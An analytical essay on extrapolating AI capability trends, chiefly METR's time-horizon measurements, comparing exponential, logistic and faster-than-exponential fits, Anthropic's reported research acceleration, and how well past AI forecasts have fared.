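A logistic curve that has reached a given fraction of its ceiling lies below the matching exponential by that same fraction. At 16 hours, a curve that will level off at 160 hours is therefore only 10 per cent below the exponential.

The next table extends four curves from 16 hours, all with an initial doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Curve | Horizon after 12 months | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
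|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 161 hours | 25 months |
| Logistic, ceiling of 4,000 hours | 156 hours | 29 months |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 141 hours | never |
| Each doubling 10 per cent shorter than the last | 230 hours | 19 months |

After a year, the curves differ by at most a factor of 1.6. A single measurement as uncertain as METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview would not be enough to tell them apart, although one of them never reaches the target.

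METR considered a logistic curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, report that METR's fit put the midpoint, where the curve stops steepening, far in the future. METR chose the time horizon partly because it has no built-in maximum, unlike a percentage score.

Ge and colleagues refitted the curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

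That comparison favours the logistic curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because the two fits minimise different errors. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so predicting 8 minutes for a model that manages 4 counts as much as predicting 4 hours for one that manages 2. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves. On that scale the second error counts 900 times as much as the first, so the last few models largely determine the curve. They also used that scale to compare the two fits. Their logistic curve has an extra parameter, and they tested it only on the data they had fitted it to.

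The simple logistic curve soon proved too low. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and this one passed close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes two months after its midpoint. Its ceiling therefore cannot have been much above four and a half hours. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, on a revised set of tasks.

Ge and colleagues' second model proposes a cause for the trend. It treats an AI system's horizon as the product of its basic ability and a boost from training it to reason, and gives each factor its own logistic curve. The curve for basic ability passes its midpoint in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning does so in June 2026. When one technology takes off as another levels off, the product of their curves can look exponential until the last one slows down. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until July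 2026 and then levels off, unless developers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

METR's November measurements show no sign of levelling off. This does not refute the model, because under it a new breakthrough would also keep the horizons rising, but that exception makes the model hard to test. Ge and colleagues list its untested assumptions, including that the two factors multiply and that no others matter. They present the model as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they also consider plausible.

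### Faster than exponential: the AI 2027 model

The best-known forecast to use a faster-than-exponential curve accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. One part of their timeline model extended METR's trend, and in its faster version each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

The argument for such a curve is that making a task longer eventually stops making it harder. A person who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one. A system that could do everything people can do, however long the task, would have an infinite time horizon, so a curve that leads to such a system has to bend upwards at some point.

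If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before and the first takes d months, the next takes 0.9d, the one after that 0.81d, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 10d. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months.

In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal criticised the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objecting, among other things, that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date by construction, that it matches METR's earlier data poorly, and that little reason had been given for its particular shape. titotal also showed that the starting horizon hardly affects the result. If today's horizon were one minute instead of 16 hours, an exponential with a doubling time of 3.6 months would reach 2,000 hours three years later, but the curve with shrinking doublings would reach it only 11 months later. The forecast therefore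 depends mainly on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and only weakly on the present level of AI.

In his reply, Lifland accepted some of the corrections but defended the faster-than-exponential version with the argument about skills. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding later, mainly because they expected AI to help less with research before then.

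titotal was right that no data supported the figure of 10 per cent. The argument for some upward bend is better, and Fithian's finding that half-hour tasks in METR's suite are barely harder for models than two-minute ones shows that horizons can leap when difficulty stops rising. But neither establishes when a bend will start or how sharp it will be.

### Breaks in the trend

Past data may follow two straight lines with a break between them rather than one smooth curve. Epoch AI compared eight shapes on four metrics, using data from 2022 or 2023 onwards. It fitted each shape to the earlier models, measured how well the fit predicted the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This is a better test than closeness to past data, because a flexible curve can follow every past point and still forecast badly.

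On the general capability index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics, two separate lines did best, one for models trained to reason and one for the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth metric, based on WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not recently focused on training for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so a break in the trend would have been hard to detect.

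On each of the three metrics that sped up, several curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. Epoch AI therefore concludes that progress accelerated but declines to give a precise growth rate.

METR found a later break at Anthropic. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic invited METR's researchers in while preparing to list its shares. METR took no payment. Over eleven weeks, its staff examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

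The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

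On Epoch AI's index, a steady gain in points corresponds to a steady doubling of time horizons. If the same holds for Anthropic's version, a horizon that used to double every seven months now doubles every 3.7 months. Across METR's interval, the doubling time would be 2.5 to 4.7 months, and seven doublings would take 17 to 33 months.

When METR included models from other developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

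*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check that estimate because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company said withheld information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

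### A jump or a steeper slope

One unusually good model can make a steady trend look faster. Suppose an index rises steadily by 15 points a year, but halfway through one year a developer releases a much larger model and the index jumps by an extra 8 points. A straight line fitted to that year's values has a slope of 27 points a year, or 1.8 times the underlying pace. A forecaster who mistakes the jump for a faster pace will expect the index to rise by 27 points the following year instead of 15.

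Claude Mythos Preview may have been such a jump. Mowshowitz writes that, based only on Anthropic's public models, one can argue that the level rose with Mythos and the pace did not change. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

A jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line also fits METR's chart. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the chart this way and found that the slope needed to rise by a factor of only 1.63, or 1.69 if the steeper line began ten weeks later to give researchers time to benefit from the new model. Without the Mythos models, the recent trend was steeper than METR's, at about 35 points a year against 29. dprkay suggests that Anthropic's smaller models were catching up by learning from Mythos, which could not continue once they came close to it.

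dprkay's best guess is that progress now runs at about twice the old pace but ran at about 1.5 times for much of 2026. The points are too few and too uncertain to choose between this account and METR's single change of slope.

Nostalgebraist, who had also criticised Cotra's 2020 forecast, questions the cause of the break in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment appeared. Nostalgebraist examines each developer's index scores separately. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

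This reading would undermine forecasts in which AI research keeps accelerating itself, because a company can adopt a given training method only once. METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025 is partly consistent with it. One of the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed also favoured an explanation other than AI, though Anthropic redacted that explanation. The main evidence against this reading is METR's judgement that AI is responsible for most of the speed-up today, but METR's reasons are redacted.

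Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress as of October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use different indices, so their results do not conflict outright, but Google DeepMind's report is a reason not to apply Anthropic's slope to the whole industry.

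### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

A disagreement about slopes can have practical consequences. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI rather than from compute or other inputs.

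In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

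The published data do not show whether progress had doubled, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above two. The baseline is also open to interpretation. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had progressed faster than that average for part of the period, the ratio under the policy would be lower.

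Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The policy allows this, so a forecast can trigger a safety rule despite the uncertainty described above.

### Changes in the causes of a trend

A straight line on a logarithmic chart shows the combined effect of several kinds of growth. For example, the growth in effective compute that Crox estimated came in roughly equal parts from training compute and better algorithms. The line stays straight only if their combined growth rate stays constant. The line doesn't show whether it will, because many combinations of causes would have produced the same points.

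Some causes of a trend can run out quickly. Suppose a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1 per cent of its training compute to 50 per cent in two years. Even if total compute stays the same, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 50-fold, but raising its share further can at most double it. dprkay suspects that the share is already too high to double again. In the same comment, dprkay notes that the OpenAI researchers who use AI most had doubled their daily spending on it to $7,500 in about five weeks, a pace that could not continue for long.

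Other causes can appear or strengthen. Extrapolating the trend from before 2024 would have missed the effect of reasoning models. Informed people also underestimated the recent acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz says the measured pace is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

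### Feedback from AI-assisted research

If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the capability being measured contributes to its own growth. Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working.

If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must supply all the extra growth in effective compute. She estimates that algorithmic progress must then run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. Crox's figures give a similar result. Doubling the pace turns 10.7-fold annual growth into 10.7², or about 115-fold. Compute still contributes a factor of 3.6, so algorithms must contribute a factor of 32 instead of 3.0, which is about 3.2 times the old growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

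Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each:

pace = constant × √labour × √experimental compute

If experimental compute stays the same, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so maintaining the faster pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks because people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

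*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the assumption that experimental compute grew no faster than before. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is a different quantity. Using a formula of Greenblatt's, which makes the pace proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, Tadepalli finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. For example, if both inputs double, the pace doubles, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. AI's share is then 55 per cent of the 80 per cent that METR credits to it, or 44 per cent.

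Under this account, future acceleration depends more on how many chips Anthropic can buy. With compute fixed, the formula requires 3.5 times as much labour for every further doubling of the pace.

Cotra's "naive extrapolation" to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds. The forecast depends heavily on the strength of this feedback, as a simplified calculation shows. At twice the old pace, what used to be a year of progress takes six months. If each such year's worth of progress multiplies the pace by a further factor m, the next takes 6/m months, the one after that 6/m², and so on.

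| Feedback factor m | First four steps (months) | Old years of progress in the next 12 months | Time for infinitely many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6, 7.5, 9.4, 11.7 | 1.8 | infinite |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 6, 5, 4.2, 3.5 | 2.2 | 36 months |
| 1.5 | 6, 4, 2.7, 1.8 | 2.8 | 18 months |
| 2 | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.8 | unlimited | 12 months |

The last three rows contain the same kind of shrinking series as the *AI 2027* curve, but with a proposed cause for the shrinkage. Infinitely many steps in a finite time are physically impossible, so some limit must eventually interrupt the series. Examples include the time needed to train models, build data centres and run long experiments.

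Moderate feedback makes little difference over a single year. With m at 1.2, Anthropic would make 2.2 years of progress at the old pace in the next 12 months, compared with 2 if there were no further acceleration. Reaching superintelligence within a year therefore requires either very strong feedback or starting only two or three years away from it at the old pace. METR's measured doubling doesn't by itself support either condition, because one change of pace doesn't show how the next will compare.

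Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That makes m less likely to be well below 1. But Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how far above 1 m might be.

### Gaps in the public data

To predict when a trend will bend, a forecaster would want to know how much each cause contributed to the past rise. That requires at least compute and ability figures for the same models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked the public record up to 12 August 2026. Of the 62 systems in his sample, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both.

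All 35 models with freely downloadable weights had compute estimates but no time horizon. Only closed models had time horizons, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. Treating these figures as missing at random ignores the fact that developers choose what to disclose. The seven models with both figures also come from a narrow period, so even a close relationship between compute and horizon among them could reflect better algorithms, longer reasoning or changes in testing.

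Costa also found that 52 of the 71 measurements in his record, or 73 per cent, came from METR's time horizon work. Those 52 share tasks, graders and fitting methods, so an error in any of these could affect them all, and agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 52 independent results. He describes his sample as selective, so the percentages do not apply to AI testing as a whole.

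Changing the tasks in a test can also change the measured doubling time. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original tasks and the larger set of January 2026. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling time of seven months on the old tasks would therefore be 5.8 months on the new ones. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a similar proportion when it changed the tasks.

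Seven models are too few to measure this effect well. Costa calculates that it would take about 31 models, tested on both versions, to detect a 10 per cent stretch in the scale with reasonable confidence. For a forecast of seven doublings at 3.6 months each, an undetected stretch of that size would move the date by about two and a half months.

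## Why trend charts persuade, and how past extrapolations have fared

People extended straight lines on logarithmic charts long before anyone measured AI this way. In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted how many components engineers could put on a chip at the lowest cost per component. The number had roughly doubled every year since 1959. Moore extended the line by ten years, from about 60 components to 65,000. In 1975 he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years, and Moore's law then held approximately for decades.

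Moore used his trend line to forecast the number of components on a chip. In 1988, Hans Moravec used the growth of computing power to forecast machines with humanlike abilities by about 2010. He was "confident" of that date, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). He estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second. His hardware forecast was right, since the fastest supercomputer passed that figure by 2002. But no computer had humanlike abilities in 2010, so he was wrong to infer ability from hardware.

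In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil plotted how much computation $1,000 could buy from 1900 onward, through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. He argued that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit, and he forecast human-level AI for 2029. METR's chart avoids one weak step in these arguments, inferring what a machine can do from its computing power, because its vertical axis measures what the machine can do. A forecaster still has to infer real-world effects from test results.

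### Reasons for trusting a line

Extending a trend line requires no theory of intelligence, so two people who disagree about whether language models understand anything can still agree on a doubling time. But without a theory, they can't tell when the trend will end or whether it covers tasks nobody has tested.

Trends in AI have also continued past many points where people predicted they would stop. Sceptics often reply that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* calls this technically true and gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology. But the sceptics' reply is little help to a forecaster without a date for the levelling off. Some trends do stop, however. The record for jet aircraft has stood since 1976, so any forecast that extended the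 earlier trend from that year has been wrong.

A crude rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott estimates how much longer a trend will last from how long it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted T years and we observe it at a random moment in its lifetime, the chance that it lasts at least t more years is T/(T + t). METR's trend has lasted about seven years, so the rule gives an 88 per cent chance of at least one more year and a 50 per cent chance of at least seven more. These figures may be too high, because people pick out trends that have been impressive so far rather than choosing them at random.

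Extending a trend line can also correct a forecaster's intuition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, whose least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, a set of problems from professional cybersecurity competitions. The median forecast was 62 per cent, and the best model scored 82 per cent. Some respondents had argued that the test was hard instead of extending its existing trend, and others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. But forecasters still use intuition to choose which line to extend, and most of the misses described below came from that choice.

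Outsiders can check a trend line more easily than an expert's hunch. ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis from public data and confirmed that the doubling time was robust to most changes. Testing whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people required data that wasn't public, so ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for it.

Companies also help a trend continue by planning around it. From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps of what each future generation of chips would require, so that suppliers could prepare. AI developers put similar effort into well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair, first in its announcements, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. This effort makes forecasts of the score more reliable, but it also makes the score weaker evidence of ability on other work. The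 effort will last only as long as investors keep funding it.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through the platform Hypermind. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 52 per cent by 2025. This surprised Steinhardt, who was not sure his own range would have reached 50 per cent.

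A Google model scored 50.3 per cent in 2022, the first year of the contest. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) places that result in the far right tail of the forecasters' predictions for that year. Hypermind's software had limited how wide a range they could enter, but one participant commented on *AI forecasting one year in* that the result would very probably have exceeded his 95th percentile even without that limit. The forecasters also had almost no trend to extend, because the only results available came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without later techniques such as having a model write out its reasoning.

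In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores on past data. They sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each method to the earlier models and predicted the leading scores among the later ones. Predicting scores directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Adding an intermediate measure of general ability reduced the error to 8.2 points with the first principal component of the benchmarks and 9.5 points with Elo ratings. Elo ratings are calculated from users' choices of the better of two models' answers.

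The real forecast used Elo ratings because they were available for nearly every leading model. A straight line gave the expected Elo rating at each date, and an S-shaped curve converted it into a benchmark score. There was a low forecast for models running in simple software and a high one based on the best published results. The choice of software matters a great deal, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in the simple set-up and 62 per cent in the best public one.

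The table compares their forecasts for January 2026, and the median forecasts from the survey of 421 people, with the best results at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, low | Pimpale and colleagues, high | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |
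| OSWorld (operating a computer) | none | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | none | none | 40% | 40.7% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach it around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached it about a year earlier than expected but well inside the interval, with a score of 1.13 that covers only five of the seven tasks. The researchers had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out gains from reasoning and from extra computation when answering. Their backtest could not have shown the size of that error because some of its test periods lasted only two months.

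The survey did better overall, but its respondents were unusual. The project AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts missed in both directions within two years. At the start of 2025 he saw a reasonable case for very fast progress, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would be able to automate all AI research by the start of 2029, from about 25 per cent to about 15 per cent. He expected horizons to double every 170 days and reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028.

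On that trend, a one-week horizon would arrive one doubling earlier, in July 2027. METR's measurements reached about a week in November 2026, eight months ahead of his forecast. He had also given a 25 per cent chance that AI would complete month-long tasks at 80 per cent reliability by the start of 2028, which he calculated would require a doubling time of 96 days. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

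Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 was out of date within weeks. When she made it, the leading horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20 per cent chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and the same chance to one above about 40. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours. Going from 5 hours 20 minutes to 24 hours takes 2.2 doublings, and more than half of those had already happened.

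METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, but Cotra revised her forecast because the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. In March she guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. In November METR reported a horizon of one working week, which is above her January median but far below her March guess, although METR had changed its tasks and the year was not over.

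She also wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a slow trend had until then been a reason to dismiss the possibility that AI would fully automate AI research within a year. She still gave this only about a 10 per cent chance in 2026, but she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled it out in the near future.

### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Someone who heard them say "six months" and assumed 6 to 18 months would have done well.

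| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon | 3 h (most forecasters), 6 h (Todd) | 3 h passed in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

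Todd was more optimistic than most of the other forecasters, and he gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow, treating a rise from 2 to 4 per cent more like one from 10 to 12. On an S-shaped curve, it is about as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20, because each roughly doubles the odds of a right answer.

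Extending a capability index avoids the second mistake. At the end of 2025, the top score on Epoch AI's index was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year. Extending that trend gives 166 in early October 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, the leading model that autumn, scored 166. The index rose steadily even though scores on FrontierMath jumped 54 points in nine months.

Surveyed experts were further off. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and doing original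 mathematics. A trend in benchmark scores could not have shown how wide that gap would be, because every problem on the benchmark has a known answer.

These results are good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026, but they do not show that forecasters always will. The misses on mathematics, programming and time horizons largely share one cause, the faster pace of progress, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared an earlier survey of 352 AI researchers, which asked about 32 milestones, with events about six years later. It concluded that those researchers, by contrast, had been "just right" on the whole.

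### Whether the expected effects followed

A forecaster can be right about a metric and wrong about its consequences, as Moravec was. The survey that forecast benchmarks well was less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 per cent did.

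A high score on a research benchmark also does not mean that AI can automate AI research. By the end of 2025, a model had beaten the human experts' score on RE-Bench, but Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike a research project with millions of lines of code.

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. If someone had correctly forecast METR's horizon but wrongly inferred mass unemployment from it, the lack of mass unemployment would not be evidence against the horizon forecast. Likewise, the speed of progress on mathematics benchmarks does not show that a forecast about jobs was right.

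By Cotra's own scoring, her forecasts for 2026 were more accurate for some kinds of task than for others. In January she described ten things that AI might do that year, an easier and a harder one in each of five areas. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts. She had given about an 80 per cent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got full marks. Progress in game play and game design was a bit ahead of her forecasts, and video was roughly on track.

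Planning a real event was also roughly on track, but only because she had expected little. She had also given AI about an 80 per cent chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and it was unclear whether it could. She had given it a 20 per cent chance of being able to organise a wedding for 100, and it was clearly far from doing so. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted, but added that she had chosen them partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

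Some forecasters now extrapolate from measures closer to the effect they care about. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their original model relied on METR's time horizons, but they list two "huge weaknesses" of that method: nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will bend upwards.

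Lifland and his co-authors now prefer to extend uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how fast uplift minus one doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, that quantity is 0.5, and the next three doublings bring their speed to 2, 3 and 5 times the original. The forecast no longer has to convert task length into usefulness, but it still needs a threshold, and companies have to estimate how much faster their engineers work. Lifland and his co-authors also extend revenue, which *AI 2027* underestimated. According to Todd, the scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion, although events overall had moved only 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

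### Which metrics and forecasts survive

A trend that has held for years looks less remarkable if it was one of many that researchers were tracking. Suppose researchers propose 20 metrics, and each has a 50% chance every year of leaving its trend. After four years, about one of the 20 will still be on trend by luck alone. If people publish only that metric's chart, its trend will look like a reliable law.

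METR's chart passes this test fairly well. Luck in the choice of metric cannot explain the growth since METR published the chart in March 2025, though it could explain why the points from 2019 to early 2025 lay close to a line. Changes to the tasks make the 20 months since publication a less clean test, and the later points rose faster than the original line. Those points are strong evidence of continued rapid growth but weaker evidence for any fixed doubling time.

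Metrics can also disappear before anyone can score a forecast. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people, but OpenAI dropped that category from its safety framework in April 2025, so the question was never answered. Benchmarks disappear when models saturate them, and tests that nobody found a way to score never appear on a chart. The tests still in use are the ones that leading models partly fail, which can hide how much models have already mastered.

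Collections of forecasts also have a selection problem. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions marks every settled forecast as falsified, so it leaves out those that came true. It includes Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985, but it cannot show how often AI forecasts fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes successes, but it collects the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five. The only correct one was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad. The other four were wrong: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 per cent of code, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are too few to estimate a success rate, and none of them tests the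 accuracy of extrapolating from a fitted curve.

### Choosing which line to show

Even honest analysts can draw very different trend lines through the same data. In August 2025 Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. At those rates, starting from GPT-5's horizon, AI would reach two-week tasks in July 2027, March 2028 and July 2028 respectively. He chose a doubling time of 170 days and noted that the faster pace in 2025 might have been a single jump when OpenAI released its model o3, followed by ordinary growth.

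The same doubt applies to METR's chart of progress at Anthropic. dprkay redrew it without trend lines, with only public models, and with only the largest type of model available at each date. dprkay worried that METR's lines framed the result strongly "when the data could speak for itself", but did not accuse METR of bad faith. With the lines drawn, a reader sees an acceleration before looking at the points, and can miss how few of them support a change of slope.

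Nathan Witkin also objects to the choice of tasks. METR had rated its longer tasks for "messiness", which was meant to capture some of the ways real work differs from a test. On the messiest half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time. Witkin argues in Transformer that a chart of this result could have been METR's headline, and that it would not have had the same impact. He is right that it would have given readers a more sober view of what models could do in early 2025. But a low success rate does not show slow growth, and a forecaster would still need to know how fast performance on the messier tasks was improving.

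### How caveats disappear

METR's chart became famous within days of its publication. Todd, in *The most important graph in AI*, wrote that week that projecting it forward "appears to get us to ‘AGI’ by 2028", and called it perhaps the most important piece of evidence for short timelines. METR had measured software tasks at a 50 per cent success rate. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, found social media posts that extended the result to tasks in general, which METR's paper had not done. None of the posts he saw considered that a trend in software might not apply to the rest of cognition.

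MIT Technology Review later called METR's graph "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told the magazine's reporter Grace Huckins that people read too much into it in "a bunch of ways", as Thompson recounts. In November 2026, the magazine attributed many of the misreadings to the complexity of METR's measures.

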